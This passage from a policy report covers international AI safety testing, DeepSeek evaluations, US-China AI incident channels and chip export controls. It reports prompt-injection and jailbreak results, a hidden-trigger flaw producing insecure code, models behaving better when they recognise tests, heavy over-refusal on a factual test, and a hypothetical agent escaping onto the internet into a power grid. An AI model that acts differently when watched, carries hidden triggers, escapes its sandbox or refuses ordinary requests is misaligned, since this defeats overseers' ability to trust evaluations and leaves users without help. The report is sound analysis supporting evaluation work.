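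One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. With only 156 tasks, chance alone could shift a score of 46% by about 8 points either way. Still, both models did much worse than the chat models in the previous exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that a model that refuses to explain a fraud may still help carry one out.

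Grading also became harder. One AI grader disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The AI graders sometimes missed that a request was malicious, as when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for having started, but some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but they were stricter in Mandarin. If every disagreement in a language had been lenient, a government relying on the second grader would have judged the agent safe up to about 41 percentage points more often than a government using human graders.

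Human judgements also varied. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to judge while others chose an answer anyway. These disagreements are as much about policy as measurement, and governments could settle many of them by agreeing on what counts as a pass before the test begins.

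Britain led the second set of tests, on hacking. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models the 40 tasks of Cybench and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each, and then varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions, removing one of the agent's tools or doubling the amount of text that a model could process during a task made no significant difference. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's performance but not the other's, and the choice of test mattered most. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the easier tasks, and the other model did so for 49%. Two laboratories making a single attempt each would therefore often get different results on the same task. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

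These results can help distrustful states as well as allies tell which differences should arouse suspicion and which shouldn't. But the members didn't all learn the same things. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya went from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money is not the whole explanation. The record doesn't show whether the two countries chose this role.

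A member that only translates and grades relies on the leading institutes to run the test properly. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also found no published joint exercise after July 2025. Since then the Network has produced advice on how to test, and its members have done their most important testing separately.

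### American and British tests before release

The joint exercises involved little secret information. The United States and Britain went further in late 2024, when their institutes tested two models before release under agreements with the developers.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first joint test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), they examined its biological, cyber and software skills and its safeguards. They next tested OpenAI's o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model in December 2024. For both models, the institutes ran what NIST calls "separate but complementary" tests and reported the results jointly.

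The o1 report shows both the value and the difficulty of sharing evaluations. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best other model the institute had tried. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of which it had written itself. O1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level ones, and the best other model solved 46%. An ally that saw only the American summary would have concluded that o1 was the most capable model yet at hacking, while one that saw only the British summary would have thought it a step backwards. Both institutes measured real capabilities, but a third government would have needed to see the tasks to combine the results.

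### Who could test Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than most people at finding security flaws. It feared that a general release would make large cyber-attacks more likely, so it gave access only to selected organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* lists a core group of 12 American technology companies and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

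UK AISI tested Mythos and published an assessment within days. It found a significant advance on earlier models but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Elsewhere in Europe, officials knew much less. Politico asked eight national cyber-security agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The European Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access.

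The difference in access between Britain and the EU suggests that legal powers alone don't secure it. Britain has no power to demand a model, but it had spent three years building an institute whose findings developers valued. The EU has the AI Act, but the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the EU little power over models that companies don't release there. The EU also belongs to the same Network as Britain, but membership didn't help it get access.

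Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, access to Mythos in late May. In June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version but that ENISA was cut off. By the end of the month Washington had let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). ENISA began testing Mythos in September, after months of argument over the terms. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026).

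ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, although similar American organisations had access. British officials worried about a wider turn towards protectionism. Some of them suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the same report by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as fast as possible.

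The British government was calm in public. The Cabinet Office said it still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. But it had reportedly already ordered an urgent review of what losing access to the newest models would mean. The European Commission had been blunter about the June order, warning that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

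One refusal doesn't prove a trend, and OpenAI's decision is evidence against one. But the episode shows that British access is insecure. UK AISI had done everything a good partner could, and it still lost access to one model without a public explanation. British officials can doubt that they will get access to next year's models without believing that the US government wishes Britain harm.

Britain has also looked to other "middle powers", countries with expertise but no leading developer. Its October 2026 agreement with Canada covers the sharing of information as well as standards. The two governments could share methods, results, transcripts and even dangerous test questions at fairly low risk, but they cannot give each other access to Mythos 5.1. Pooling their knowledge would help them use whatever access they get. Two countries are too few to bargain for more, but a much larger group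 could, since American companies want to sell to customers in its member countries.

### When competitors test each other

Companies have also tried to share tests with a rival. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but OpenAI's o3 generally did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so it made few errors but was less useful.

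OpenAI and Anthropic each published some findings that favoured the other, which makes the results easier to believe. Anthropic had recently cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over commercial use, but it still allowed access for safety tests. Rivals can evidently keep safety testing separate from commercial disputes when both want to.

A mutual audit reportedly fell through in 2026, which is understandable because an audit would normally go further than the 2025 tests did. Those tests used models that were already on sale, so apart from the relaxed safeguards, each company learned little that a paying customer couldn't. An audit normally extends to internal records and unreleased models, where a competitor could learn how the other company trains its systems. Companies therefore face the same trade-off between transparency and security that armies do. Governments that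 want to test each other's models could also begin with released ones, as CAISI does when it tests Chinese models, and seek access to unreleased ones later.

### Why nobody accepts another country's AI tests yet

If allied governments recognized each other's AI evaluations, they would not have to repeat them. The nearest precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which governments accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States began it in 1998, and it had 26 members by 2014.

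A manufacturer that wants a certificate pays an approved laboratory to test one version of its product against written requirements. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which the other members then accept. They are willing to do so because experts from other countries periodically watch each certification body handle a real case. Even close allies can still refuse a foreign certificate for equipment that will protect classified information.

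The criteria have seven levels of assurance, and members originally accepted each other's certificates up to level 4, at which the laboratory examines source code. In 2014, after sixteen years of practice, they cut this to level 2, which doesn't require source code. They kept recognition up to level 4 only for products tested against detailed requirements that members had jointly helped to write for that type of product. They made the change because they were concerned that laboratories in different countries were not producing comparable results at reasonable cost. They had announced it in 2012, before Snowden's disclosures, so it was not a reaction to them.

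AI evaluations fall short of even the narrower version. Governments have not agreed on what makes a frontier model acceptable, their graders still disagree about what counts as a pass, and no Network member inspects another's testing. A certificate also applies to only one version of a product in a stated configuration, but AI developers keep changing their models and filters. The Network warns in its guidance that even two companies hosting the same model may provide materially different capabilities. A firewall maker gives the laboratory what it needs because it wants the certificate, whereas an AI developer can refuse a foreign institute access because it can sell its model without the institute's approval.

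The members could still start small by accepting each other's scores for a fixed version of an open-weight model on a public, automatically marked test, provided they also share the full logs. Any member that doubted a score could then repeat the test. This would save some duplicated work and give the institutes practice at checking one another's results. It would not yet cover evaluations involving weapons, agents or unreleased models, for which members most need to rely on their allies' findings.

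## Testing and warning between the United States and China

Allied institutes that compare results usually trust each other to report what they found. The United States and China don't have that trust, so each has reason to test the other's technology itself. Britain tested equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for ten years without getting a conclusive answer.

### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

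Huawei supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and broadband networks. In 2010, to reassure the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and took guidance from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board, led by a senior GCHQ official, that published a report every year.

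The inspectors worked from source code, the form of a program that people write and read. They searched it for flaws, attacked the equipment in a laboratory, and told Huawei and the network operators what they found. But the equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. To confirm that they had read the right code, the inspectors needed to compile it themselves and get the same binary that British networks were using.

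They could not do this reliably. Compiling the same code twice can give different binaries if the compiler version, settings or folder names differ, and Huawei did not control these closely enough. A mismatch could therefore mean either that Huawei was careless with its builds or that it had installed a different program. In July 2018 the oversight board said it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control.

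Its 2019 report was harsher. The inspectors had found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software of one mobile base station, and some of the versions had publicly known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. So the inspectors had good evidence that Huawei's engineering was poor, but little evidence about its intentions. They couldn't rule out a deliberate flaw, because in code this messy it would look like an accidental one. They also couldn't say whether Huawei was worse than its European competitors, because Britain didn't inspect those companies in the same way.

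In January 2020 the British government knew all this and still let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G networks. In May the United States began requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence if they used American technology to make chips to Huawei's designs. In July Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre reasoned that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar chips and design tools, and that it could no longer be confident of judging the resulting equipment. Washington and many Conservative members of parliament had already been demanding a ban, so the sanctions may also have given ministers a convenient reason for one. Nothing the inspectors found between January and July caused the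 government to change its mind.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek

Testers of an open-weight AI model can confirm which model they have, so they avoid the Huawei inspectors' problem with binaries. The weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, come as files. A tester can download the files, calculate a short fingerprint of them and confirm that they are the ones everyone else has. The developer doesn't need to consent, can't send the tester a specially cleaned-up copy and can't watch the test. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so the tester has to work out what the model does mainly by giving it tasks.

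In July 2025 the White House told CAISI to study Chinese models, including whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. That September CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It ran the weights on its own servers and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using 19 tests. Its main findings were:

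- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20% more tasks.
- GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 tests, at an average cost 35% lower.
- Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material.
- When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
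- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

Eric Hartford, a developer who modifies open models, called the evaluation a political attack. He pointed out that CAISI had found no back door and no sign that the models sent data to China, and he accused it of treating ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat. He has a point about the presentation, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the absence of a back door doesn't make the 94% figure wrong.

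A more serious objection is that the comparison was uneven. CAISI could use GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are closed models, only through access that their developers gave it, and the developers' filters may have stopped some of the malicious requests. DeepSeek also filters requests to its own service, but CAISI tested the weights without those filters. This is unfair to DeepSeek if the question is which company runs the safer service, though it's the right test for a government worried about criminals, who would download the weights and run them without any filter.

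DeepSeek had made a similar distinction. In a paper in *Nature* two weeks before CAISI's report, its researchers rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about equal to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it much higher with DeepSeek's filters added. The Chinese government has questioned motives more than it has disputed the figures. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times.

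CAISI has since tested other Chinese models. It judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in late 2025, though still behind the leading American models. It also found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. That estimate relied partly on tests that CAISI has kept private, so a Chinese laboratory cannot repeat the whole evaluation even though it can download the same model.

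Testers can also miss flaws in a model they have downloaded. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time on ordinary requests. The rate rose to 27.2% when the request included the irrelevant detail that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had intended this. It thought the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. Testers found it only because they thought of mentioning Tibet. A developer that wanted to hide bad behaviour could choose a far less obvious trigger, and nobody has a reliable way to find such triggers.

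Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones, because the best American models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. They can freely examine open American models such as gpt-oss. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has tested American and Chinese models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed its red lines. If China becomes more cautious about publishing its models' weights, the United States will lose much of its advantage in testing.

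### How China tests its own models

China has had compulsory AI tests for longer than the United States has had voluntary ones, but they were designed to address different risks. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and most concern the content of the model's answers. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions. Staff check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

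A Chinese developer can't easily satisfy both this standard and CAISI, because Chinese regulators expect some answers that CAISI counts as misleading narratives. Officials who want to compare tests for hacking or weapons would be wise to leave out political content.

Chinese regulators are now paying more attention to what models do. In a commentary in Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration recently called for monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing and protection against loss of control. The administration and the planning commission have sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin think China still needs its own government testing teams with enough computing power, and tests before release.

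Only five of China's ten leading AI developers published safety results with any model release over the past year, according to the consultancy Concordia AI, cited in the Korea Times. Concordia also found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. So China has researchers who could discuss test methods with American specialists, but half of its leading developers released no safety results with their models over that year.

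### Models that recognise a test

American and Chinese testers share a problem that neither government causes. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. In one set of Anthropic's trials that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts.

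To see what this does to a comparison, take a model that misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test tasks, testers will measure a rate of

$$0.20\,(1-r) + 0.01\,r.$$

An American laboratory with realistic tests, 20% of which the model recognises, would measure 16.2%, while a Chinese laboratory with cruder tests, 80% of which it recognises, would measure 4.8%. Both laboratories are honest and test the same model, but each might conclude that the other had rigged its result. More attempts wouldn't remove the difference, because it doesn't come from chance.

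Exchanging tests could make this worse, because a developer that knows exactly what a foreign test looks like could train its model to behave well in that setting, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to emit less when they detected an official emissions test. The two countries could reduce this risk by sharing only their methods for making tests realistic, not the scenarios. They could also compare ways to search inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Outsiders can attempt this with any open-weight model, but for a closed one they need the developer's help.

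### What rivals could safely exchange

An exchange between the United States and China can be useful even if they share less than allies do. The table lists possible limits on what each country would share.

| | What they could exchange | What they would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How to build a realistic task, how many attempts to make, how to grade them | Questions about weapons, working attacks, the best ways to bring out a model's abilities |
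| Risk thresholds | The test result at which a developer should delay a release or tighten security | How close unreleased models are to that result |
| Incident reports | What an agent did, when, and how its operator stopped it | Flaws that nobody has fixed, the model's training, how defenders spot intruders |

Test methods are the hardest of these to divide. The prompts and tools that bring out a model's full hacking ability in a test can also help someone hack, and each side would worry about teaching the other more than it learned. Sharing thresholds gives away much less. An American official who knew at what point Chinese developers say they would hold back a model would still not know whether they would do so. But by comparing thresholds, the two sides could at least find out whether they worry about the same dangers.

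The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it was fitting them with electronic locks that prevented firing without a code. An American official described the idea publicly in 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt such locks, but in the 1990s the United States turned down Chinese requests for help with them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has compared the two cases, argues that rivals can share a simple safety technology by describing it in general terms, whereas a complex one requires their engineers to work closely together, which reveals more. By this reasoning, advice on test design would be safer to share than a working system for controlling an AI agent.

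### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. At a meeting that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Neither can check that the other is complying, but agreeing required little of either because neither has an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision.

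In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials expected the talks to show Washington some of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly, in remarks carried by The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that he didn't think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who feared that safety was a cover for American control would have found support for that view in his remarks. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap between the two governments'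 accounts of the whole summit, in which Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI again in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The Bloomberg column had argued that safety talks must be kept apart from economic bargaining. These talks excluded chips, but the same negotiators also bargain over tariffs.

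Days later Xi visited Washington. The two governments' written accounts of their agreements differ slightly. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place by November. It also said China had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording.

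Neither text defined an incident or specified what each side would have to tell the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) immediately pointed out. The two governments also described the purpose differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have the central role. Bessent presented the channel as a result of Beijing's alarm. In an interview reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), he said the Chinese had not realised how powerful their open models were until the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He also said he planned to propose a notification process, which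 suggests that the September agreement had not produced one.

On 10 November Bessent was more specific about the coming summit in Shenzhen, saying he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had previously offered the other anything from its testing.

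Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's account the next day was much more definite. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

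These accounts don't contradict each other, but only the American one contains a military commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find that commitment in any written statement released after the talks, so China could deny the 2026 version without contradicting anything it has published. The US government has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered fewer decisions, but both governments put it in writing.

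Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned the exchange of testing practice. The alert system had made little visible progress either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore it, and that its scope and operation were unclear. An agreement to explore the system is weaker than the September announcement that they would establish a channel.

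On 3 December the Trump administration, acting without China, agreed deadlines with the companies that had signed its AI accord. By the end of the month each is to hire an outside auditor and announce controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If these controls work, American companies should at least notice more of the incidents that the channel is meant to cover. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

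### An agent in the other side's power grid

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent, without being told to, gets out onto the internet and enters the maintenance network of a Chinese electricity company. Two days later, Chinese engineers notice logins from American servers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this sort of case before Shenzhen. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

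The developer is best placed to report the intrusion, but it may take weeks to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Even then, no federal law would require it to tell Washington, so the channel should also let the victim ask questions. Chinese officials could send the login times and source addresses and ask whether an American company recognised them. For this to work, each government needs one office that answers at any hour and can reach every major developer. Responsibility is scattered in the United States, where the Treasury has led the talks, CAISI tests models and other agencies defend networks, and it is at least as scattered in China.

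It's also hard to tell which country an agent comes from. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. So an intrusion by an American model may be the work of Chinese users or of anyone else. The developer of an open Chinese model may have no record of its use, because the user can run it on a computer in a third country. Bessent describes such models as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and free of guardrails. If the channel covers only what developers can see, it will carry far more reports about closed American models than about open Chinese ones, and American officials may mistake this for Chinese secrecy.

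A good definition would cover any AI system that enters or disrupts important computer systems in the other country without the reporting government's orders and in a way that could look like an attack. This includes the agent in the power grid even if it broke nothing. A definition based on the amount of damage would work badly, since nobody knows the damage at first and the victim may want to hide it. The first definition leaves out each side's spying, which neither would report anyway, and some events that people have suggested including, such as a market crash or the theft of a model. Those events may deserve a warning too, but they call for different experts and carry less danger of mistaken retaliation.

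Even with a clear definition, the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. Timing makes a large difference. Suppose that China thinks only 10% of such intrusions are accidents. It also thinks that the United States would give warning of an accident before China noticed it 60% of the time, but would do so for a deliberate attack only 5% of the time, since that would give the attack away. If an early warning arrives, the chance of an accident becomes

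$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 57\%.$$

If the United States offers the same explanation only after China complains, it is much weaker evidence of an accident. To use invented numbers, suppose an innocent government would say it was an accident 90% of the time and a guilty one would say so 80% of the time. The explanation would then raise the chance of an accident only from 10% to 11%. The general result holds whenever an attacker would lose much more by confessing early than by making an excuse late.

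The warning can also include details that China can check, such as the agent's addresses, the accounts it used and the files it opened. If the Americans say they shut the agent down at noon, its logins should stop at noon. These details don't prove that the intrusion was an accident, because a deliberate attacker would know them too. But Chinese engineers could use them to remove the agent's access and see whether anything remained, which matters more to them in the first hours than the motive. The engineers would not want to reveal how they detected the agent, so the channel should not require the victim to confirm each detail.

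### When nobody answers the line

People often compare the planned AI channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages had taken about twelve hours to reach the White House and be translated. The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a telephone, so leaders had written text and time to think. It used coding machines that anyone could buy, so neither side had to reveal its secret ciphers. Operators sent test messages every hour.

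In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose by letting one government explain alarming activity before the other could misread it. But Soviet forces could check Johnson's explanation by watching the aircraft, and an AI agent inside a computer network is much harder to watch.

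A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for what the messages should contain. Each government promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The state that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. An AI agreement could include the same duty, so that a government that reported a runaway agent would also have to do everything it could to stop it.

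The United States and Russia extended their crisis links to cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later, the Obama administration used one of these links to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The link carried the warning and the Russian reply as designed, but it could not settle a dispute about a deliberate operation. American officials still believed that Russia was responsible, and Russia still denied it.

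American attempts to reach China during crises have often failed because Chinese officials did not answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin, China's president, would not take President Bill Clinton's call for almost a week. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get senior officials to answer. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

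China also suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. American officials tend to think a crisis line should be protected from politics. Chinese officials have been more inclined to treat contact as part of the political relationship, and as something they can withdraw to show displeasure. Some also fear that reliable safety arrangements would encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China. Beijing could reason the same way about AI if it thought that an easy way to apologise for stray agents would make American companies less careful with them.

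Junior officials may also be unable to answer a warning without instructions from above, while an AI agent can do harm within minutes. The two governments could lower this risk by having the AI line run by technical staff who are allowed to acknowledge a warning and exchange login records without asking a minister. The staff should also exchange test messages every day, as the hotline's operators did, so that they are used to communicating before a real warning comes.

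The defence ministries have started similar work. Their working group on crisis communication first met on 2–3 November 2026 and discussed how to exchange information promptly. The AI talks have so far depended on trade negotiators and on two presidents who get on well. The trade truce those negotiators arranged expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses while they still run the AI line, Beijing could suspend both at once.

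## Chip controls and the suspicion of built-in surveillance

The officials who negotiated the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing kept chips out of the discussion. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the US government can influence who else can train and run large models.

In a supply agreement, one state lets another buy advanced chips, or rent them through a cloud service, on conditions about who uses them, where they stay and whether anyone may resell them. An export control is a law that one state imposes alone. It forbids exporters to send certain goods to certain places or customers without a licence. A state that signs a supply agreement has accepted its checks, whereas a state subject to an export control may regard the same checks as spying. In practice the two overlap, because the United States carries out its supply agreements by changing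 its export controls.

### What the Emirates promised, and who checks

In May 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a one-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The Emirati company G42 would build the site and run it with American partners. The Emirates promised strict measures to prevent chips from being diverted to people who are not allowed to have them. The two governments would also tighten checks on customers' identities, and only large American cloud companies and approved providers could use the computing power, the department said.

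The Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

The Emirati ambassador in Washington described the checks as regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). But only the American government can cut off access to the chips, so its reading of an audit will matter more than the Emirati government's. At the first meeting of a joint working group in March 2026, American officials called their commitments ironclad but tied continued access to "demonstrable security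 compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

Fourteen months after the announcement, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), wrote part of the deal into American regulations. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Companies owned by the Emirati state do not qualify as government agencies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight approved American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

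The agreement gives both governments a reason to comply. The chips arrive over several years, so Washington can hold back the next shipment if it finds that chips have been diverted, and the Emirates can hold back investment. But the Emirates have little protection if Washington changes its mind, because the Commerce Department can rewrite its regulation without asking them.

### American policy since 2022

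In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The United States acted alone, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that the measures' long-term effect would depend on whether partners such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU joined in. Washington also adopted a policy under which the Commerce Department would automatically consider restricting trade with a buyer if a foreign government prevented American officials from checking what that buyer had done with its goods.

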